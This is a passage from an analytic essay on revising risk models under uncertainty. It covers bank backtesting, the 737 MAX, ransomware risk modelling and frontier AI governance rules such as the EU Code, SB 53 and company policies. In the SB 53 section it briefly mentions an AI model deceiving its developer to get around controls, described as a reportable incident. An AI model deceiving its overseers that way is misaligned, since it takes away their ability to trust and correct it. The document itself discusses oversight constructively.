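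More importantly, Sniedovich argues that info-gap measures robustness only near the starting estimate, which under severe uncertainty is likely to be badly wrong. The company's answer of 1.33 would be the same whether its engineers thought the failure rate could reach 3 or 300. The answer also changes with the starting estimate. In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor who needs a return of 10 estimates that two assets will return 16 and 14. The most robust split puts 60% of the money into the first asset, with a robustness of 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust split is even, with a robustness of 14.1. To choose between these splits, the investor would have to know which estimates to trust, and so would not be facing severe uncertainty.

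Ben-Haim answers this kind of criticism, without naming Sniedovich, by arguing that the range around the estimate has no fixed size and usually grows without limit. Nobody has to assume that the estimate is correct, because the purpose is to find out how wrong it can be. Deciding how much robustness is enough remains a value judgement. He also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, increasing robustness also increases the probability of success, even though that probability is unknown.

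This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't answer most of the criticism. The range may grow without limit, but the calculation stops at the first value where the action falls short. A manager who started from Model B's four failures a month would find that unrestricted operation falls short even with no allowance for error. The company has also so far allowed for error only in the average number of failures. If Model C is true and a common fault costs 60, failures average 0.9 a month, well within the limit, but unrestricted operation earns only 1.

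The limit of 2.33 is still worth knowing because it describes the company's finances well. But it doesn't show how close the company's safeguards are to that limit, so the company has to monitor them to find out.

### Assumptions that carry the plan

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army and described it in a 1993 report. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify the load-bearing ones, whose failure would make the plan fail. They then ask which of these could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose a signpost to monitor, which would show that the assumption is weakening. They may also take shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

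This sorts the company's assumptions differently from a statistical test. The plan still works at two failures a month, so the load-bearing assumption is "failures average less than 2.33 a month", not "failures average exactly one a month". "Failures are independent" is load-bearing only if six simultaneous failures would cost more than about 47. If they would, failures at several customers on the same day would be a good signpost, duplicating the shared component would be a shaping action, and buying insurance would be a hedging action. "The monitoring system reports every failure" is also load-bearing, although no test on the monthly counts can check it.

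A signpost becomes a trigger when planners commit to act once it reaches a set value. Planners can add triggers to a plan they don't intend to replace. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a project that worked out what the agency should monitor while it carried out the investments it had already chosen. The project did not compare rival strategies.

### From a tipping point to a trigger

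In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands published a method called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. It starts from tipping points, the conditions in which a measure stops meeting its objective. A dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. When this happens depends on the climate, but planners can work out that threshold without knowing the date. They then draw a map of alternative routes, like a metro map, on which each tipping point marks where people must change from one measure to another. The map shows which early choices would close off later routes, such as building houses behind today's dike, which may leave no room for a wider one.

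People have to act before the tipping point, because a new measure takes time to plan and build. If conditions change at a steady rate, the latest safe trigger is

$$\text{trigger} = \text{tipping point} - \text{rate of change} \times \text{lead time}.$$

Suppose an existing flood barrier can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 30 years. Work on the replacement has to begin when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. If the sea rises by 1.5 centimetres a year, work has to begin at 15 centimetres.

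The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, applies this reasoning to London. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from storm surges since 1982, but the sea will eventually rise too high for it to do so. In its 2023 update, the agency planned to choose an improved or new barrier by 2040 and have it working by 2070, which leaves thirty years for design, permission and construction. These dates depend on forecasts, so the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and revises the plan if they change faster or slower than expected. The 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

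### Late signals and false ones

The trigger formula depends on planners seeing the trend, but in practice the trend is mixed with chance variation. The number of closures seems a natural signpost for the Thames Barrier, which becomes less reliable if it has to close more than about fifty times a year. The barrier closed fifty times in the winter of 2013–14, but mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, and it closed only a few times a year for the next few years. Planners who ordered a new barrier because of that winter would have mistaken chance variation for a trend.

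Missed signals are just as much of a problem. Bloom simulated a planner who uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the Colorado River. In 2012 she assigns a 50% probability to declining supply, 25% to severely declining supply and 25% to everything else. In the simulation, flows stay near normal until 2020 and then fall to severe levels. By 2040 she has ruled out the ordinary futures but still hasn't fully recognised that the decline is severe.

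More sensitive triggers reduce this delay. When Bloom made the Colorado triggers more sensitive, the plan missed its targets in fewer futures, but its possible costs varied more widely. Even the responsive plans spent too little in some of the driest futures and too much in some of the wettest. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence similarly found in 2018 that, for rising seas in New Zealand, they could design triggers that would almost certainly be reached before the tipping point, but it was hard to avoid acting too early. Communities should therefore decide beforehand how much premature action they would accept.

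The company can calculate how this problem affects its own trigger. Suppose its contracts require three months' notice before it restricts the service, the monthly failure rate is rising by 0.05 each month, and it monitors the total over the past year. The tipping point is 2.33 failures a month. The notice period lowers the trigger by 0.15. The yearly average lags five and a half months behind the current rate, which lowers the trigger by another 0.28. The trigger is therefore an average of about 1.91 failures a month, or 23 in a year.

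At the last point when notice would still be early enough, there is only about a 52% chance that the yearly total has reached the trigger of 23. Lowering the trigger to 17 raises that chance to 91%. But it also raises the chance of a false signal in any given year from 0.3% to 10% if failures are still averaging one a month.

If failures rise by 0.2 a month instead, the same calculation gives a trigger of 0.63, which is below the present average of one. The company would have to give notice now, with no sign of trouble, and adjusting the trigger cannot fix this. It would do better to change the contracts. If they allowed it to restrict the service immediately, the trigger would rise to 1.23, and monitoring a shorter period would raise it further.

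## How people and regulators have replaced risk models

Even if the AI agent company writes good triggers, it still depends on its managers to act on them. Researchers have studied how readily people change their minds in games with coloured balls, where the experimenter can calculate the right answer. Bank supervisors and aviation regulators have faced similar decisions with money and lives at stake.

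### Too quick in some settings, too slow in others

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had students watch a computer draw from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. The students knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% a draw, and the mix of colours, which ranged from 60:40 to 90:10. In the first experiment, 40 students saw 18 sequences of ten balls and estimated the probability of a switch after every ball.

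The setting should greatly affect these estimates. Suppose the first two balls are blue. With 60:40 urns and a 2% chance of switching, Bayes' rule gives a 7% probability that the computer has switched. With 90:10 urns and a 20% chance, it gives 96%. The students adjusted for the setting, but far too little. They under-reacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings, and most where the urns were very different and switches were common. A typical blue ball there should have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by 12.

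Another 50 students had the easier task of predicting the next ball's colour, for 9 cents a correct answer. They should have started predicting blue once the probability of the blue urn passed 50%. On average, they started at 11% in the most stable and noisy setting and at 90% in the most unstable and precise one. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect", because people respond to the signal and neglect the system that produced it. Random error doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it remained in a further experiment with 32 students, which used sequences chosen to give nearly the same Bayesian answer in every setting.

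A statistical test of the working model corrects only part of this bias. The chance of drawing two blue balls in a row from the red urn is 16% when the mix is 60:40 and 1% when it is 90:10, so a fixed threshold automatically allows for noise. But neither probability depends on how often the computer switches urns, so a company still has to allow for the frequency of change when it chooses its threshold.

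Practice helps people only a little in detecting change. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) kept each of 240 students in a single setting for 20 rounds and told them after each round whether and when the switch had happened. The students still earned about 15% less than a Bayesian would have. Of 48 comparisons between pairs of settings, 43 showed the earlier pattern, and 40 still did in the last four rounds. The students improved mostly in settings with precise signals. In noisier settings, the best response to one round could do badly in the next, so the students learned little from the feedback. A company that replaces its risk model once every few years gets far less practice than these students did, and it may never find out whether a replacement was right.

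### Beliefs that stay put and then jump

People also often fail to react to evidence. Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2021), in *Belief adjustment*, asked 245 participants to work out which of two urns a computer was using. One urn held seven white balls and three orange, and the other held three white and seven orange. The computer drew from the same urn throughout each series of eight draws. Every draw was informative, so a Bayesian would have revised the probability each time. On average, participants in the basic version left their estimate unchanged on 19 of 49 opportunities, far more than rounding could explain.

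Henckel and colleagues separate the decision to revise from the size of the revision. A typical participant revised about half the time even when there was almost no new evidence, and more often as the evidence against their last answer built up. When participants did revise, they made about 80% of the change that Bayes' rule called for since their previous revision, so they usually made up for most of the evidence they had ignored. Participants varied widely, though, and about a third overreacted when they revised.

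This somewhat resembles keeping a working model until a test rejects it, although only about 22% of participants waited, as conventional statisticians do, for evidence significant at somewhere between the 1% and 10% levels. About half were willing to revise on almost any evidence. The experiment also gave everyone both hypotheses at the start, so nobody had to think of a new model to jump from one probability to another. It supports the idea that people keep beliefs for a while, but provides much less evidence about how they replace them.

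Distraction made people slower to react. Some participants could also count the ones in a grid of zeros and ones, for no pay, during the main task. They left their answer unchanged 27 times on average, and when they revised it, they made only 56% of the change implied by Bayes' rule. This is a good reason for the company to make its alarm restrict the service automatically, or to have someone who isn't also responsible for sales respond to the alarm.

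### One model or an average?

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested whether people average over models, as expected utility requires, or choose one. They recruited 300 Americans online and gave each seven tasks. In each task, two "robots" proposed different ways of filling bags A and B with six balls each. The computer chose one robot at random to fill the bags, chose a bag at random, and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball's colour and estimated the probability that it came from bag A. They also saw the correct answer under each robot's proposal, so they only had to decide how to weigh the two.

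In one task, the first robot put six purple balls in A and one in B, while the second put one in A and two in B. The other balls were orange. If the ball was purple, the probability that it came from A was 86% under the first proposal and 33% under the second. The correct combined probability is 70%, because seven of the ten purple balls across both proposals are in A.

| How participants weighed the two models | Share of answers | Answer after a purple ball |
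|---|---|---|
| Used only the model that fit better | 33% | 86% |
| Gave both models equal weight | 18% | 60% |
| Used only the model that fit worse | 12% | 33% |
| Followed Bayes' rule | 8% | 70% |

The shares count answers within two percentage points of each rule's prediction. In follow-up experiments, using only the better-fitting model remained the most common choice, even when a third robot's prediction was the correct Bayesian answer. Yet the average answer in the main study was only about five percentage points from the Bayesian one. A group can therefore come close to the right probability by averaging its members' estimates, even if hardly any of them would come close alone.

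When the models have equal weights, Ortoleva's rule also picks the better-fitting one, but only after a surprise. These participants chose again after every ball. Their choices show that people often act on one model, but not that people keep it until a test rejects it.

Switching models this freely can lead people to the same conclusion whatever the evidence. In the same task, an orange ball fits the second robot's proposal better, and under that proposal the probability of A is 56%, although the right answer is 36%. Someone who always picks the better-fitting model will therefore think A more likely than not after either colour. A participant's answers to the two colours should have moved in opposite directions, but in about half of the 300 cases where Aina and Schneider could compare them, they did not. The company's managers could make the same mistake by crediting quiet months to good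 safeguards and blaming bad months on attackers they have since blocked. Each explanation fits its own month, and both support running the service unrestricted. This is a strong argument for making people commit to a model before the results come in.

### How bank supervisors count failures

Large banks have worked under such a commitment since the 1990s. With their supervisor's permission, they can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. The model produces a daily value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, published a backtest for these models. Each quarter, the bank counts how many of the last 250 or so trading days brought a loss greater than the value at risk. A correct model should produce two or three such breaches on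 average.

The count puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone and determines the multiplier that turns the model's estimate of risk into required capital. In the 1996 rules the multiplier started at 3. In the Basel Framework's current chapter on backtesting, it starts at 1.5 because the capital calculation now measures risk as the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, although the backtest still counts breaches of the 99% limit.

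| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier, 1996 | Added to the multiplier, current | Probability if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 0 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 0.20 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.08% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03% |

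If breaches are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of landing in the yellow zone in any given year and about a one in 4,000 chance of landing in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone can try to persuade its supervisor that the breaches were bad luck, but in the red zone the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong.

The penalty also adds roughly enough capital to cover the error found in the backtest. Ten breaches in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the model's limit on 4% of days instead of 1%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the true 1% limit is about a third higher than the model's, and the red zone raises the multiplier by a third under both versions of the rules. The bank can therefore keep using a doubtful model while it builds a better one.

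Under the current rules, a bank must also stop using its own model to calculate a trading desk's capital if the desk has more than 12 breaches of its 99% limit in a year, or more than 30 of a 97.5% limit. The bank must then use a standard formula that regulators wrote, so it doesn't have to find a replacement in a hurry.

The backtest is much better at clearing good models than at detecting bad ones. If the true chance of a loss exceeding the limit is 2% a day, twice what it should be, the model still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. The test also counts breaches without regard to their size or timing. Ten small breaches spread over a year have the same effect as ten huge ones in a fortnight, although the second record is much more alarming and suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

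### The breaches of March 2020

The 1996 text already addressed this problem. A sudden change in markets can cause many breaches for a single reason, and the text suggests that supervisors might then have the bank update its model quickly instead of treating each breach as a separate failure.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, markets moved violently and many banks had breaches close together. The rules, applied mechanically, would have raised capital requirements just when supervisors wanted banks to keep lending and trading. The European Central Bank offset the increase by lowering another multiplier it controlled. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase against capital they held for risks their models left out. In June the European Union changed its law so that supervisors could leave breaches from 2020 and 2021 out of the count if they did not result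 from a deficiency in the model.

There was a good case for relief, because if every bank has to sell at once to meet its capital requirement, prices fall further and losses grow. But leaving breaches out of the count is harder to defend than offsetting the extra capital they require. A risk model is supposed to cover bad markets, and a cluster of breaches in a crash is evidence of how well it does. The British approach eased the penalty but still counted the breaches, so a supervisor could ask later why the model had failed.

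### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds.

There was already some evidence against this. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the 2020 final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Pilots in the tests therefore had only one problem to diagnose, instead of the several they would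 face at once in a real failure.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people aboard. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond. In early December the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that without a software fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

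The estimate of fifteen crashes covered some 4,800 aircraft flying for several decades, or about one crash for every 10,000 to 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service, the chance of another crash in the next four months was only about 1%. The US transport department valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so a 1% chance of losing about 170 people was an expected loss of some $17 million. Grounding several hundred new airliners for four months would have cost far more. Someone who trusted the estimate and maximised expected utility could well have let the aircraft fly.

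Trusting the estimate was a mistake. The fleet had flown for fewer than 400 aircraft-years before its first crash, so its record suggested a crash rate more than 20 times as high as the estimate. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, but in this one the crew had also failed to do what the safety assessment assumed they would. The new instructions depended on the same assumption, because they still required pilots to diagnose the fault in time. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about pilots' responses had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

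On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the crew had switched off the electric control of the tail, as the instructions required, but could not then move it by hand. US investigators later argued that the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its high speed, had also contributed. China grounded this type of aircraft on 11 March and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the fleet, then grounded it the next day. It allowed flights again in November 2020, requiring simulator training and software that compares two sensors.

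### Who could stop, and what delay cost

The Basel Committee set its thresholds in public, before it knew which banks would breach them, and anyone could calculate how often a good model would fail. The FAA had a method for estimating risk, but there was no published number of crashes or level of risk at which it had to ground the aircraft. Its officials had to decide whether to ground it after the first crash, while airlines waited for an answer and the manufacturer was already working on a fix.

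Counting breaches, as banks do, would not have helped the FAA. Banks get about 250 results a year from each model, and most breaches cost only money. The FAA had one crash, and waiting for a statistically convincing number of crashes would have meant waiting for more deaths. A better trigger would have been any serious accident in which pilots failed to respond as the safety assessment assumed. One such accident had happened by the end of October 2018, and the FAA could have acted on it without estimating a crash rate.

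Both regulators could enforce a decision. Bank supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement, and the FAA could ground the fleet by itself, as it eventually did. But whoever can enforce a threshold can usually relax it too. The European Union did so openly in 2020, by changing the law and setting an end date. The FAA had made no commitment, so it had nothing to relax. After the second crash, foreign regulators, who could close their own airspace without the FAA's agreement, acted first.

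Banks could also survive delay much more easily, because a bank with a poor model has capital to absorb some of its losses and must hold more as breaches accumulate. The 737 MAX had no comparable margin, because the measure meant to protect passengers between the two crashes depended on the assumption in doubt. The second crash, which an earlier grounding would have prevented, killed 157 people. By January 2020, Boeing had put its own costs from the two crashes and the grounding at more than $18 billion, far more than an earlier grounding of a few months would probably have cost.

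## What frontier AI risk assessments assume and what forces a revision

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, are in a position closer to the FAA's than to a bank's. The harms that worry them most are rare and severe, so they can't wait for many failures to show that their assumptions are wrong. They need to know before release what they are assuming and which events should make them reconsider.

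### What the risk model contains

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its AI system to extort money from small firms. Its risk model starts with a path to harm, in which a gang finds a firm with unpatched software, breaks in, steals and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom. The path requires a capability, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. The developer must also assume how often its safeguards will stop requests for such help, who will use the system and with what tools, and how well the victims defend themselves. Finally, it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

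In older industries that judgement often rests on a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody could confirm the aviation figure from experience alone before putting an aircraft into service, because under the rule of three that would take three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts, which they can test separately.

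Most frontier AI developers use capability thresholds, levels of model skill at which they must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that crossing such a threshold shows only that harm is possible, not how likely or severe it would be, and that thresholds leave out facts about the world, such as how many people want to cause harm.

### A model of ransomware attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm itself in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They followed the six steps of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choosing scenarios, modeling each one, estimating the risk without AI, choosing indicators of what AI can do, estimating how AI changes the risk, and combining the estimates.

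They chose nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In one, a criminal group of about ten people attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in their public-facing software. The expected annual loss in each scenario has four factors:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = N \times f \times P \times D.$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is how many attacks each attempts in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. An attack needs several steps, such as getting in, moving through the network and encrypting files, and it fails if any step fails. $P$ is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before, so small improvements in the steps multiply. An attack with five steps that each succeed half the time succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step's success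 rate to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

One of these factors, the number of groups, depends heavily on judgement in the baseline. Murray and colleagues estimated that about 700 individuals and groups rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that roughly 200 of these are professional groups of the right size, 40% of those attack firms of the right size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

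The assessors reasoned that an attack takes about five days of one person's work, so a group of six could attempt six a week. This seemed too many for a small group to organise, so they halved it, which gives about 150 attempts a year. Historical figures suggested 350. The assessors settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying attempts per group by the number of groups gives 2,000 a year using the most likely values, 75 using the low ends of the ranges and 20,000 using the high ends. These totals do not yet include estimates of the chance of success or the damage.

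The risk models account for AI through two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. When the risk models were run in October 2025, the best scores used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a March 2025 paper, explains why a benchmark score doesn't simply convert into a risk. No existing cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, and there was little history to learn from, so early risk models had to rely heavily on expert opinion.

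For the small-firm scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor on the assumption that an AI system could solve a given benchmark task, then discussed their answers and estimated again. A full set required 50 estimates from each expert, which is too much work to repeat for every scenario, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate five experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting increase in total risk differed between the human and simulated experts by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

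A computer then drew thousands of values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two it lowered it, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the average of the fitted distribution is

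$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the limits. With limits of 1 and 40 around a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The expected number of attackers has fallen by a quarter, although nobody has claimed that AI discourages attackers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The model is more useful as a list of assumptions that people can check. For example, some gangs have stopped encrypting files and now only steal them. If the share of gangs that do both fell from 40% to 20%, the estimated number of attackers in this scenario would halve, though the estimate for a separate scenario might then need to rise. The researchers expect to keep updating such models, and to retire and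 replace some of them.

The risk model's estimates assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so they describe the risk if every safeguard fails. A developer would have to add the effect of safeguards before using the model to decide on a release. The benchmarks will also stop being useful indicators once a system solves every task, because further improvement can't raise its score.

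### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The July 2025 text of its Safety and Security chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers who sign the Code must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

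This second requirement amounts to naming triggers in advance. The AI agent company could list "failures average more than 2.33 a month" and "several customers have failures on the same day" as triggers. But the developer writes its own list and could keep it short or vague.

Signatories must update the report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new findings that cast doubt on the earlier tests. Incidents with similar models also count, including those of competitors.

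The deadline depends on what caused the update. If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it should finish "within a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The developer must get a confirmed update to the AI Office within five business days. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report.

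The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. So the AI Office could learn of a cyberattack within a week and then wait months for a revised account of why the model is still safe to use.

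The Code is less clear about what happens during those months. A developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. But the Code doesn't set a fallback mode that applies automatically while the developer is still deciding. A bank's capital requirement, by contrast, rises with the number of breaches even while the bank disputes what they mean.

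The Code is stronger on safety margins, which must allow for later improvements in the model, for people getting around safeguards, and for errors in the assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose last three assessments were too optimistic should therefore widen its margin for the fourth. Someone who isn't responsible for the core business must also support and monitor risk management, which should help when an alarm would cost the company money.

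### California's law and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts similar duties into law for large frontier developers but requires less of them after a surprise. The table uses the three best-known company policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

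| Rules | What triggers a reassessment | Who judges | What must happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model, or the yearly review of the developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer must follow its own published framework |
| Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports on its models and safeguards | Anthropic | No general duty to pause |
| OpenAI | Signs that a model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" capability | An internal advisory group recommends and the leadership decides | At High, no release without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
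| Google DeepMind | A test result suggesting that a model is near or at a "Critical Capability Level" | Internal governance bodies | Review of a safety case before release |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident even if no one is harmed, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a sensible trigger because such deception shows that an assumption has failed, as the pilots' response did in the first 737 MAX crash.

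Anthropic's earlier policy had a firmer rule for the time between an alarm and a fix, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Competition makes it hard for a company to pause alone, but a rule that depends on competitors can't guarantee a fallback mode. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its rules.

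In all four cases the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. Ziosi and colleagues add that some companies treat their thresholds as points at which to stop, while others treat them as triggers for more safeguards. Companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU Code requires.

### "Cannot rule out"

A rejection test favours Model A, the working model, because the company keeps it until the evidence against it is strong. Several developers have done the opposite with dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, if the company couldn't show that an AI model was sufficiently below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. On this basis, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, without having established that the model needed them.

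OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating the system as High in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It applied the same precaution to cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

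These decisions make sense because one mistake would be much worse than the other, and none of them required OpenAI to reject a model of low risk by a statistical test. The AI agent company's choice between Models A and B illustrates this. In the table, restricting the service when A is true always loses 4 a month, while the loss from leaving it unrestricted when B is true varies. The starting probability of B is 5%.

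| Monthly loss if B is true | Restrict if B's probability exceeds | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 15.2 to 1 for B before restricting |
| 50 | 7.4% | 1.5 to 1 for B before restricting |
| 500 | 0.8% | 6.6 to 1 for A before lifting restrictions |
| 5,000 | 0.08% | 66 to 1 for A before lifting restrictions |

The burden of proof reverses at a loss of 76, where a 5% chance of B is just enough to justify restricting the service without any evidence. Expected utility can therefore produce the "cannot rule out" rule from ordinary probabilities and large stakes alone. A test with a fixed false-alarm rate cannot produce this rule, because before any data arrive it keeps A, however bad B would be.

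The same arithmetic explains why it is hard to rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer's tests would miss the capability one time in three because the testers don't know how to draw out the model's full abilities. A clean result is then at most three times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. Repeating the tests won't help if they miss it for the same reason each time. To reach 66 to 1, the chance of missing the capability must be below about 1.5%, which few developers could honestly claim for a new kind of system.

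A developer that took "cannot rule out" literally would treat every model as Critical, because nobody can rule out everything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a version of this problem: if a catastrophe would be infinitely bad, then any chance of it, however small, makes the risk infinite, and multiplying probability by severity no longer helps anyone choose. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets them stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A developer using the "cannot rule out" rule likewise needs to state how small a probability counts as ruled out.

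The precaution can also hide differences between models. If a company labels three successive models High because it can't rule the capability out, nobody can tell from the label whether the third is far more dangerous than the first. The company should keep measuring the capability after it applies the label. Otherwise it may be late to notice that a model has reached the next threshold, or it may keep unnecessary restrictions.

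### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case gives step-by-step reasons, supported by evidence, for accepting a system as safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual parts as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For example, "The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack" is a claim, and a low score on hacking tasks is evidence. The argument has to explain why the low score is a reason to believe the claim.

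In aviation or nuclear power, engineers write a specification, build to it and check the result. The safety case then stays largely settled until the design changes. Lee and colleagues argue that this approach works badly for AI because developers discover many of a system's capabilities only after training it. The system can also change without its owner's knowledge. If the AI agent company built its agents on another firm's model, an unannounced update to that model could immediately make Model A's failure rate out of date, while the safety case still described the old system.

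In December 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer, borrowed from self-driving cars, in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case and set a limit for each indicator. When an indicator passes its limit, software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful, and people then revise the argument. Lee and colleagues build on this idea by adding a registry of approved versions and a validator, a tool that a regulator or accredited outsider could use to check the case.

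For the AI agent company, the claim "failures average less than 2.33 a month" could depend on the monthly count, and the claim "our monitoring catches every failure" could depend on how many planted failures the staff detect. If the staff found only half of them, the software would mark the monitoring claim as doubtful, and also the claim about the average, even if the monthly counts looked excellent. This is an improvement over testing each assumption alone.

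The indicators resemble the signposts of assumption-based planning and have the same weaknesses. With twenty independent indicators that each have a 1% monthly false-alarm rate, the company would have at least one false alarm in about 18% of months. A claim with no good indicator stays in place. The software can show that an argument has lost its support, but it can't write a replacement.

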